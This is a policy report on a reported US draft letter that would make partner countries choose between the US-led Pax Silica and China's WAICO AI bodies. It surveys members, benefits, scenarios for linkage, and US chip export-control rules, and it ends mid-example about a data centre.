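# Expected effects of the US demand that AI partners choose between Pax Silica and China's WAICO

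## What did the United States draft, and which two groups would countries choose between?

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both an American-led group on artificial intelligence and a competing one. The American-led group is Pax Silica, which Washington launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. The competitor is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that China and 28 other countries founded on 16 July 2026. The State Department had not sent the letter as of the latest published account, from November 2026. Its effects on trade in chips and minerals, technical standards and access to AI models can so far only be forecast.

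### The draft letter

Reuters published its story on 14 August, and outlets such as TechCentral in South Africa and the Taipei Times reprinted it. Reuters had seen an undated internal draft and spoken to one US official, who asked for anonymity. The draft is addressed to the governments that signed the US-sponsored AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026.

The US draft urged governments to "choose deliberately" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment", more than a subscription, and said that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China, but the anonymous official made the target clear by referring to an initiative that China had designed.

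On its face, the phrase about duplicative initiatives covers only groups that both duplicate Pax Silica and conflict with American expectations. A government that wanted to stay in both groups could therefore argue that WAICO is mainly about training and technology sharing while Pax Silica is about supply chains, or it could ask which American expectations WAICO conflicts with. Reuters quoted no test for duplication or conflict, no deadline and no procedure for removing a member.

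The threat also suits some of the addressees poorly, because the penalty Reuters described is exclusion from the US-led coalition and they are not full members. Estonia signed the AI statement in June but joined Pax Silica only as an observer, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). For Estonia, the letter would be a warning about whether it could join fully later.

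Reuters could not establish when Washington meant to send the letter, or whether officials would reword it first. The most recent account is *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, an opinion column by Allen Alekeyev (2026) that the Astana Times published on 9 November. Alekeyev wrote that the letter had not been sent and that its wording might still change, but gave no source. The phrasing is close to what Reuters wrote in August, so the column may repeat that report rather than reflect a fresh check. The State Department has confirmed nothing and told Reuters that it would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

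### The American reason and the Chinese reply

The anonymous official summed up the purpose of the letter as "you can't have it both ways". The official said that a country presenting itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem undercuts that claim when it joins a Chinese project with a competing vision for AI. The official did not cite any leaked technology or broken promise. According to Reuters, Washington was alarmed because Kazakhstan had joined both groups, the only country known to have done so.

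Reuters also wrote, in its own words, that by making countries choose, the United States hopes to deprive China of resources in the race to build the most advanced AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, has publicly presented it as defensive. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he argued that opponents were turning AI supply chains into tools of political coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". He also described a race on three fronts: better technology, American systems as the global default, and secure supply chains. The second aim goes well beyond defence, and it helps to explain why membership of a Chinese-led AI body would bother Washington even where no chips or minerals change hands.

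China's embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology. "Such actions will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests," a spokesman told Reuters.

The demand fits poorly with how the State Department described Pax Silica at the launch. In a statement carried by LatestLY, its spokesperson's office called Pax Silica "not about isolating others" and a way to coordinate with partners who want to stay competitive. An official could reconcile the two by saying that a country that chooses WAICO isolates itself, but a government told to choose may see no difference between that and being isolated by the United States.

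### What the two sides are competing to supply

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their frontier models but do not release the trained parameters, so customers depend on the company, and on the US government, for continued service. Users can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. Chinese developers have made rapid gains with open-weight models, and President Xi Jinping promoted these models as an alternative to American technology when he announced WAICO.

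An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a good, technology or service goes to a foreign country or person. Advanced chips are the familiar example. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also blocked exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and lifted the block about three weeks later, after safeguards were introduced, as Nadeau noted in *Why Pax Silica Is About More Than AI Chips*, a bulletin from the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo.

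The only threat in the draft, as far as Reuters described it, is exclusion from Pax Silica. Reuters did not report linkage, a stronger measure that would make export licences, investment or model access depend on which group a country belongs to. Washington has the legal tools for linkage, at least for chips and models, but forecasts that countries would lose access to either assume a step beyond the reported threat.

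### Pax Silica

The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is about a page and a half long in a copy that the Lithuanian government published in 2026. It consists almost entirely of beliefs and intentions. The signatories encourage joint work on every layer of the AI supply chain: software, frontier models, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, mineral processing and energy. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and build ties with reliable suppliers. They intend to act together against dumping and overcapacity, and to cooperate to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". In return, they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

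None of that is enforceable. The Declaration does not provide for dues, votes, a secretariat or a procedure for admitting or expelling members. It does not mention China, although its passages on overcapacity and non-market practices repeat long-standing US complaints about Chinese industrial policy. The wording also varies slightly between copies. The December 2025 version, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, has a paragraph recalling President Donald Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy, but the Lithuanian copy does not.

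At Pax Silica's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Helberg presented the group's loose form as a strength, calling it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (IANS, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a technology policy fellow at the think tank ORF America, describes a hub-and-spoke design, with a common declaration on top of separate bilateral agreements between Washington and each partner. Bean supports the initiative but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean also found few tangible results by the summer of 2026.

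The group nevertheless grew quickly. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* counted fifteen signatories before the June summit, with Taiwan endorsing the principles under a separate arrangement. Ten more signed that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). One was the European Union, for which the European Commission signed, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The total of 25, which excludes Taiwan, matches Bean's count of 24 countries plus the EU. In the main analysis in the Institute of Geoeconomics bulletin, Andrew Capistrano counts 24 members, including the EU. This small difference is unsurprising, given that the text is non-binding and Taiwan has a special arrangement.

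News of the draft letter did not deter every prospective member. On 28 August, two weeks after the Reuters story, a note from the Lithuanian Government Chancellery, *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), proposed that Lithuania join the Declaration. Lithuania is an EU member with no seat in WAICO, so it would give up little by accepting the demand for exclusivity.

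An inner circle of ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. Bureaucracy Times noted in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) that this text does not name China either, and that it leaves open how the signatories will carry out their promises. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from the records it examined how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

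None of the ten belongs to WAICO. Washington may have found a quieter way to get what the draft letter demands, by moving the serious work into a smaller group whose members would not have to leave WAICO. This is an inference from the list of names, and neither outlet reported it as the purpose. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain.

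### The AI Opportunity Statement

A different text, formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, determines who would receive the letter. Governments and reporters have also called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity and the Pax Silica AI declaration, so it is easily confused with the Pax Silica Declaration. Thirty-five governments signed it on the day of the June summit.

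The Pax Silica Declaration is mostly about supply chains and economic security, while the statement begins with regulation. The signatories support rules that favour innovation and investment and let companies test and deploy AI. They plan joint research on energy, minerals, skills and chips, and will "explore opportunities" to export their AI technology together. A third part covers private capital, data centres and access to computing power, and welcomes both open and closed models. Helberg said at the summit that governments should put opportunity before restriction in their approach to AI.

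The statement's commitments are weaker still than those of the Declaration. Reuters described the signatories as having symbolically agreed on a common purpose, whereas members of Pax Silica also get access to shared investment opportunities. The statement has no clause about other memberships, so nothing in its text gave a government that signed in June reason to expect a letter two months later about which other bodies it might join.

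### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement there a year later. It is more formal than Pax Silica because it is an independent intergovernmental organisation with a treaty-style agreement, a permanent seat and its own organs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), says its purpose is international cooperation and global governance that steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", in line with the purposes of the UN Charter.

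The fullest English summary of the agreement comes from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China. SESEC, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, describes a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may create working groups and subsidiary bodies, and may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state can join. The work has three priorities:

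- building AI capacity in developing countries, through training, joint research and technical cooperation;
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting open-source projects;
- helping the United Nations to carry out its digital and development goals.

Xi announced WAICO on 17 July as China's answer to a call from the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. Guterres added that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. Xinhua is China's state news agency and picked the remarks that suited it, but Guterres's presence still makes it harder for Washington to persuade third countries that WAICO is merely a Chinese front.

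Eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony. Five of them (Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table below compares the 37 WAICO members listed by SESEC, grouped by region, with the 21 Pax Silica members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The Pax Silica list is incomplete and dates from the day of the June summit.

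| Region | Pax Silica (21 named members) | WAICO (37 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Japan, **Kazakhstan**, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Middle East | Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Iran, Oman |
| Europe, Russia and the Caucasus | European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
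| Africa | none named | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Americas | Argentina, Costa Rica, United States | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

SESEC reported that WAICO's members were still working out its leadership and governance, and its summary does not explain how the Council votes, who pays for the Secretariat or what a member must do. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026) that Chinese officials met the other signatories the day after the signing to discuss matters including how to build and run the organisation. The American complaint that WAICO's expectations conflict with those of Pax Silica is hard to support while the members are still deciding what WAICO will expect of them. Standards are one possible source of conflict,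 but SESEC leaves open whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led ones.

### Does either text forbid joining the other group?

The Pax Silica Declaration does not bar signatories from joining other groups, so the State Department would be adding a condition that no country has signed. The closest it comes is the words "trusted" and "reliable" and the passage on keeping sensitive technology from undue influence. The American official's argument about credibility rests on much the same idea. Neither China's foreign ministry nor SESEC mentions a bar on other memberships in describing the WAICO agreement, and WAICO's open admission suggests there is none.

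Not all US plans fit that condition. Pax Pass is a US project to verify and speed up shipments of AI-related cargo, starting in Panama. Bean reports that its second phase would include countries outside Pax Silica, among them Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO.

The missing clause doesn't legally protect signatories, though. A treaty organisation would normally need a procedure to remove a member in good standing, but the Pax Silica Declaration gives its signatories no right to stay. Washington could stop inviting a country to meetings and leave it out of projects without winning a vote or breaking any rule.

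## Which countries are exposed, and what would exclusion take from them?

Only Kazakhstan would face an immediate choice if the State Department sent the letter, because in October 2026 it was still the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Many other governments have an indirect stake, because they belong to one group and rely on the other side for technology or trade. Pax Silica has delivered little so far, so they would lose little from exclusion alone. They could lose much more if Washington also made export licences depend on membership.

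### Who would receive the letter?

The State Department published the names of the 35 governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement in late June, according to MLex. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, put Pax Silica's membership at 25 in August, so at least ten signatories were outside the group. Bahrain is one of them. Its ambassador signed at the June summit, but Pax Silica had not formally admitted the kingdom, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

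Bahrain, like Estonia, could lose only the chance to join Pax Silica later. The draft seems to cover such cases. *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* (El-Taher, 2026) reports that the draft warns that joining the Chinese initiative could affect a country's current or future participation in Pax Silica.

Pax Silica's membership is a little uncertain. In June, Helberg suggested that Italy would soon join, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Italy appears to have signed on 31 July, yet ITIF still counted 25 signatories two weeks later. The Netherlands' status is less clear. The National listed it as a member in June, but earlier in the year the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) had described it as a partner that chose not to sign despite repeated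 American approaches. Neither country belongs to WAICO, so the letter would not force either to leave it.

Singapore could be the next country in Kazakhstan's position. It was one of the seven original signatories of Pax Silica and has been invited to join WAICO. On 9 September, almost four weeks after Reuters reported the draft, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other international AI initiatives (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). Singapore is not among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC names, although some online lists already count it as one.

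Most of Singapore's neighbours have joined WAICO instead of Pax Silica. Singapore and the Philippines are the only members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in Pax Silica, while five others signed the WAICO agreement at its founding, according to 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Brunei and Vietnam joined WAICO two weeks later, bringing the total to seven of ASEAN's eleven members. Thailand and Timor-Leste are in neither group. ASEAN has no common position on either body, so each government would have to respond to the US demand on its own.

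### Countries that rely on both powers

A dual-aligned state relies on both the United States and China for technology, trade or investment, whether or not it has joined both groups. The table lists ten such countries. The last column roughly compares their goods trade with the two powers in 2024, before the 2025 US tariff increases, and the gaps may have changed since.

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | Larger goods-trading partner of the two, 2024 |
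|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Member since June 2026 | Founding member | China, by a wide margin |
| Singapore | Original signatory | Invited, undecided in September 2026 | China, with the US fairly close |
| South Korea | Original signatory | No | China, with the US fairly close |
| Australia | Original signatory | No | China, by a wide margin |
| United Arab Emirates | Member since January 2026 | No | China, by a wide margin |
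| Malaysia | No | Founding member | China, with the US fairly close |
| Vietnam | No | Member since 31 July 2026 | China, with the US fairly close |
| Indonesia | No | Founding member | China, by a wide margin |
| Brazil | No | Founding member | China, by a wide margin |
| Uzbekistan | No | Founding member | China, by a wide margin |

China was the larger trading partner for all ten, including those in the American-led group, so trade does not predict which group a country joined. Australia, for example, trades far more with China than with the United States but was among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration.

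Goods trade is also a poor measure of what a country would lose by ignoring the letter. A country can have modest trade with the United States and still depend on American chips, cloud services or AI models for its data centres. Brazil sells China large quantities of soya and iron ore, but the reported draft does not cover those sales.

South Korea, Australia and the UAE could accept the American demand without leaving any organisation. The risk for them is that China could retaliate against governments that endorsed the demand, or that Washington could extend it from membership to trade. Christopher Cytera, a semiconductor executive and non-resident fellow at the think tank CEPA, pointed to a contradiction in American policy that would make it hard to persuade partners to accept a wider demand. The United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee, while asking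 partners to coordinate their own export controls. Cytera quoted Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who made the same point.

Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam, Brazil and Uzbekistan have no Pax Silica membership to lose, whether or not they receive the letter. The demand would make it harder for them to join later, because they would have to leave WAICO first. They could also lose some American projects that are open to non-members. Exclusion from Pax Silica would change almost nothing for WAICO members such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, which have lived under US sanctions for years.

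WAICO has less weight in AI than its size suggests. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that its members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, but China alone has more than two-fifths of those people, and SESEC notes that most of the other members have limited technological capabilities. Pax Silica has fewer members, but they include makers of advanced chips and chip-making materials, as well as wealthy Gulf investors.

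Washington's willingness to give up a member depends partly on why it wanted that member. The Atlantic Council found that Pax Silica chose countries for what they could contribute: chip manufacturing in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, engineers in India, energy and capital in the Gulf. Cytera thought that political alignment with Washington mattered more than technical strength, and noted that Germany and Taiwan were missing from the early signatories. Germany has since joined, which weakens Cytera's example but doesn't show which view is right. Expelling Kazakhstan would hurt the group if contributions matter most, because the Atlantic Council also judged that Australia and India could not meet the group's mineral needs alone. But if alignment matters most, a member that also sits in a Chinese-led body is a problem whatever it contributes.

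### What members get from Pax Silica

Exclusion from Pax Silica would mainly deprive Kazakhstan of future opportunities. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* explains the decision to join as part of a plan to move beyond supplying raw materials by processing critical minerals at home, attracting high-tech factories and building data centres. The government also wanted to train engineers and export technology. Pax Silica promises none of this, but it offers Kazakhstan a way to negotiate with the United States and meet investors.

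The first benefit is access to shared investment projects, which Reuters named as the main difference between belonging to Pax Silica and only signing the AI statement. At least three members had committed money through their sovereign wealth funds by spring 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. A country that left could still negotiate with those funds directly, but it would lose the introductions and political backing that come with a joint project.

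The State Department's own contribution would be the $250 million Pax Silica Fund, which would provide foreign assistance for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. The department also hoped to attract private and sovereign investors. It said it would work with Congress to allocate the money, but Bureaucracy Times stressed that the announcement did not itself appropriate any funds.

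The $250 million fund would be small even if Congress paid for all of it. Cytera put the state aid for a single chip factory that the Taiwanese company TSMC is building in Dresden at around €5 billion, roughly twenty times as much. If the State Department divided the fund equally among the other 24 signatories, each would get about $10 million. A well-chosen project could still matter to a smaller economy, particularly if the American money attracted private investment.

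Members also get help with buying American AI products, which the Atlantic Council called "concierge" services. Foreign companies, however, appear ineligible to join the consortia that bid under the Commerce Department's AI export programme. The department's March guidance also did not include a separate American promise to bring partner countries' leading companies into the US supply chain. Pax Silica thus helps its members more as customers than as suppliers. A country that lost the service could still buy the same products if export rules allowed it.

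The most concrete project is a system for checking cargo in Panama, apparently the one Bean called Pax Pass. It would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. It would also use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to flag risky ones. Trusted shippers could get faster clearance. National customs authorities would still decide what to let through.

The US State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants puts the programme's total funding at $50 million, covering the pilot in Panama and a second phase elsewhere. Only US companies, non-profit organisations and universities could apply, so the money would go first to an American organisation, which would build the system for Panama. Applications closed on 20 August. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by 17 November that the department had chosen a winner or that work had begun. It also found that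 the public grants listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0, though this does not prove the money was unavailable.

Countries outside Pax Silica could also benefit from the second phase. The State Department told applicants that the beneficiaries could include economies it was courting as potential partners, and that it would choose them after the pilot succeeded. It could therefore include Indonesia, as Bean reported it planned to, or drop Indonesia because of its WAICO membership. Either choice would be an administrative decision about foreign aid and would not require a change in export law.

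The newest benefit for the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration is a place in its working groups, whose members would help decide what counts as sensitive technology and how to protect it. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. An excluded country would mainly lose influence over rules that the ten might adopt later.

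Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did Germany, the Philippines or the European Union, so its absence is no evidence that Washington expelled it. The ten signatories are the seven countries that founded Pax Silica in December 2025 and the next three to join: Qatar, the UAE and India. They signed at what Bureaucracy Times called a "Founders Retreat". The order in which countries joined therefore explains the list at least as well as a wish to keep out countries with ties to WAICO.

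### Three ways the demand could develop

The effects of the draft depend on what Washington does next, and there are three main possibilities.

- **No letter.** The State Department never sends the draft, or rewrites it so heavily that the demand for a choice disappears. No country loses its place in Pax Silica. Governments have still read about the draft in the press, and some may delay joining WAICO in case the idea returns.
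- **Symbolic exclusion.** The department sends the letter and removes, or refuses to admit, countries that stay in WAICO. They lose invitations, investment introductions and any share of the fund. Their companies can still buy American chips and use American models on the same terms as before.
- **Linkage.** The department sends the letter, and the US government also makes export licences, investment or model access depend on the answer. Countries that stay in WAICO could then lose technology they already rely on.

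Symbolic exclusion would need no new law and would do the excluded country little direct harm. The indirect harm is harder to judge. A company planning a large data centre in Kazakhstan might read exclusion as a sign that export restrictions would follow, and build elsewhere. Symbolic exclusion could therefore have some of the effects of linkage before any rules changed.

Linkage would require action by the Commerce Department as well as the State Department. Commerce licenses chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and consults other departments on applications. It could publish a rule that treats WAICO members less favourably, which companies could plan around. Or it could keep the existing rules and refuse or delay individual licences, which would be quicker to introduce but hard for outsiders to tell apart from ordinary security reviews. US export controls have long served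 foreign policy as well as national security, as the Atlantic Council notes, so officials could plausibly cite membership of a rival body as a reason.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for licences to buy AI computing power. The UAE, India and Singapore were in the second tier, and objected to being kept at least a generation behind the leading technology. The second Trump administration withdrew the framework, and all three countries later joined Pax Silica. A new rule based on membership would restore tiers and add a political test for entry.

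Other forms of linkage would need different steps. The Commerce Department could restrict access to frontier models with an order like the one it used against exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The State Department could withhold its own foreign aid by choosing other recipients. Restricting private American investment in WAICO members would be harder, because the Treasury's programme for screening outbound investment is aimed mainly at China. Extending it to countries such as Malaysia or Brazil would probably take a new executive order or an act of Congress.

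Neither Reuters nor El-Taher reported that any official had announced a link between WAICO membership and access to US technology. El-Taher wrote that countries relying on American technology might face export controls, and 商傳媒 cited analysts who warned that Singapore could face US technology sanctions if it joined WAICO. Both are forecasts by outside observers. The lack of an announcement is only slightly reassuring, because the Commerce Department could start refusing licences without one.

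## Would the supply of AI chips split in two?

The draft letter would affect who can buy AI chips only if US officials began to treat WAICO membership as a reason to refuse an export licence. US export rules decide who can buy the chips, and in late 2026 they did not follow membership of either group. Exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, while the government of the United Arab Emirates could import them without one. The supply was already partly divided. Washington had kept the best chips and chip-making machines from China for years, and in 2026 Beijing held back American chips that Washington was willing to sell.

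### How an AI chip is made, and where

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and AMD design an AI chip's circuits with specialised software. Lithography machines, which come mainly from the Dutch company ASML, use light to print the circuits on silicon wafers. A factory then builds up the chip layer by layer. For the best processors, that factory usually belongs to TSMC in Taiwan.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. These stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor, and their capacity limits how much of an AI model it can access quickly. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, which is then tested. Manufacturers install these units in servers with cooling and network equipment.

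Except for the row on servers, the table follows the breakdown in *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

| Step | Main locations | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States, Germany | Both | None |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Accounts of Dutch membership differ | None |
| Pure materials and other machinery | Japan | Japan | None |
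| Making the processor | Taiwan, South Korea | South Korea; Taiwan by separate arrangement | None |
| Memory | South Korea | South Korea | None |
| Packaging and testing | China, Malaysia, Vietnam, Philippines, Singapore, Mexico | Philippines, Singapore | China, Malaysia, Vietnam |
| Servers | Mostly Taiwanese manufacturers, with plants in several countries | Taiwan by separate arrangement | None |

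Pax Silica's members and close partners control most of the steps in the chip supply chain that are hardest to copy. They are weaker in packaging and testing, where three of the six main locations belong to WAICO. The most demanding packaging for AI processors is done largely in Taiwan, but many of the ordinary chips in the same servers go through Southeast Asia for packaging or testing.

A complete split would therefore require American companies to move work out of Malaysia and Vietnam. The parts of the draft that Reuters reported don't include that requirement. A complete split would also be slow because the industry is specialised. Elcano counted more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market.

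### How US rules reach chips made abroad

Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States. Washington still controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. According to the US law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the rule applies only if the product is of a listed type and its destination, user or intended use is also covered.

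An Nvidia processor made in Taiwan meets the first test because TSMC uses American software and machines to make it. Advanced AI chips easily meet the second test because their version of the rule applies to destinations worldwide. The Commerce Department kept that worldwide scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

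The controls can also apply to products that contain a controlled chip. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but the November control on data centres has no such exemption. It would apply even to a server assembled in Mexico if the server contained a covered American processor.

Foundries, which make chips for other companies, must also check their customers. Rules Commerce introduced in January 2025 require a foundry to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip if the designer lacks US approval. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule left fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Malaysian start-up could therefore find it harder to have its chip made in Taiwan.

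### Licences for third countries and the fear of diversion

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve licence applications, refuse them or attach conditions. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Helberg said at a briefing that the State Department takes part in reviewing every advanced chip licence. The State Department, which drafted the letter, therefore already has a say in each decision.

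Political pressure can also change how fast BIS works. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals for the chip. Similar pressure could slow applications from WAICO members.

The rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Diversion means that a chip sold to an approved buyer ends up with someone who could not legally have bought it.

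Concern about chips being diverted explains the list better than WAICO membership does. The list includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which are founding members of WAICO, but also Singapore, which is in Pax Silica, and Thailand, which is in neither group. The rule also restored licence requirements for several existing groups of countries, including those under US arms embargoes. Kazakhstan has long been in one of these groups, so joining Pax Silica probably did not exempt it from licensing.

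One way officials fear AI chips could reach China is smuggling, which Elcano says has run through the UAE, Taiwan and elsewhere. A current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that made chip deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The other route, legal until recently, was for a Chinese company to leave the chips where they were and rent them over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that selling remote computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

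The November rule narrows that gap. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, a small part of a large AI data centre. Operators already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

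Companies based in the United States are exempt from the new licence requirement for the five countries if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule restricts who may own advanced chips in those countries more than whether the chips may go there.

BIS can also act against governments. Stan reported that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules. WAICO membership would not by itself determine whether a country faced those penalties.

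The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This matters for the chances of linkage because the White House would not have to wait for Commerce to draft a rule if it wanted to punish WAICO members.

The conditions that a licence can carry are clearest in the January 2026 rule on sales to China, printed in the Federal Register (2026). Exporters must show, among other things, that:

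- the buyer has adequate physical security and screens its own customers;
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment;
- total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half the number sold to US customers;
- the sale will not delay American orders.

The buyer's ownership also matters. Under the January rule, BIS can consider chip sales to buyers in China case by case, but it presumes refusal when a Chinese-owned company wants the same chip for a site in a third country. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of obtaining an H200 for Shenzhen than for Kuala Lumpur.

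None of the January conditions concerns Chinese equipment at the site. Such a condition would make little sense for a data centre in China, but BIS could add one to a licence for another country.

### Faster routes to American hardware

The State Department began piloting a "concierge" service for Pax Silica signatories in February 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *State Department Launches AI Export 'Concierge' Pilot for Pax Silica Partners*). An official can identify a supplier or explain a form, but the service does not replace a licence.

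The Commerce Department's AI export programme is more likely to be a fast route to AI chips. Its consortia sell complete packages of hardware, models, security and applications, and approved consortia may get quicker licence reviews and priority for federal financing. The programme also excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

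The International Trade Administration said Commerce received 78 applications. However, the faster review would apply to the approved package, so Pax Silica membership alone would not be enough to get it.

The UAE gained far more in July 2026, when the US government moved it into a favoured export group that includes NATO countries and other allies. The UAE government and approved companies, including the Emirati AI company G42, can now import advanced chips without a licence, as can US companies operating there, such as Microsoft and OpenAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS also promised to look favourably on applications to supply MGX, an Emirati investment company.

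Freifeld reported that the reasons for this treatment were the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Membership of Pax Silica does not explain it, as Israel is a founding signatory but is not in the favoured export group. The UAE also got American chips on excellent terms despite its large trade with China.

The easing also drew objections about diversion. Freifeld noted that earlier licences for G42 were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticised the easing on similar grounds. The November rule partly addresses that concern, because its control on large-scale rentals to Chinese companies applies worldwide, so it should cover data centres in the UAE.

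### A data centre with American processors and Chinese switches

Suppose a country belongs to both groups, and exporters need licences to send chips there. A local company has a data centre with 2,000 Nvidia H200s, connected by switches from the Chinese company Huawei, and wants to buy 2,000 more processors.

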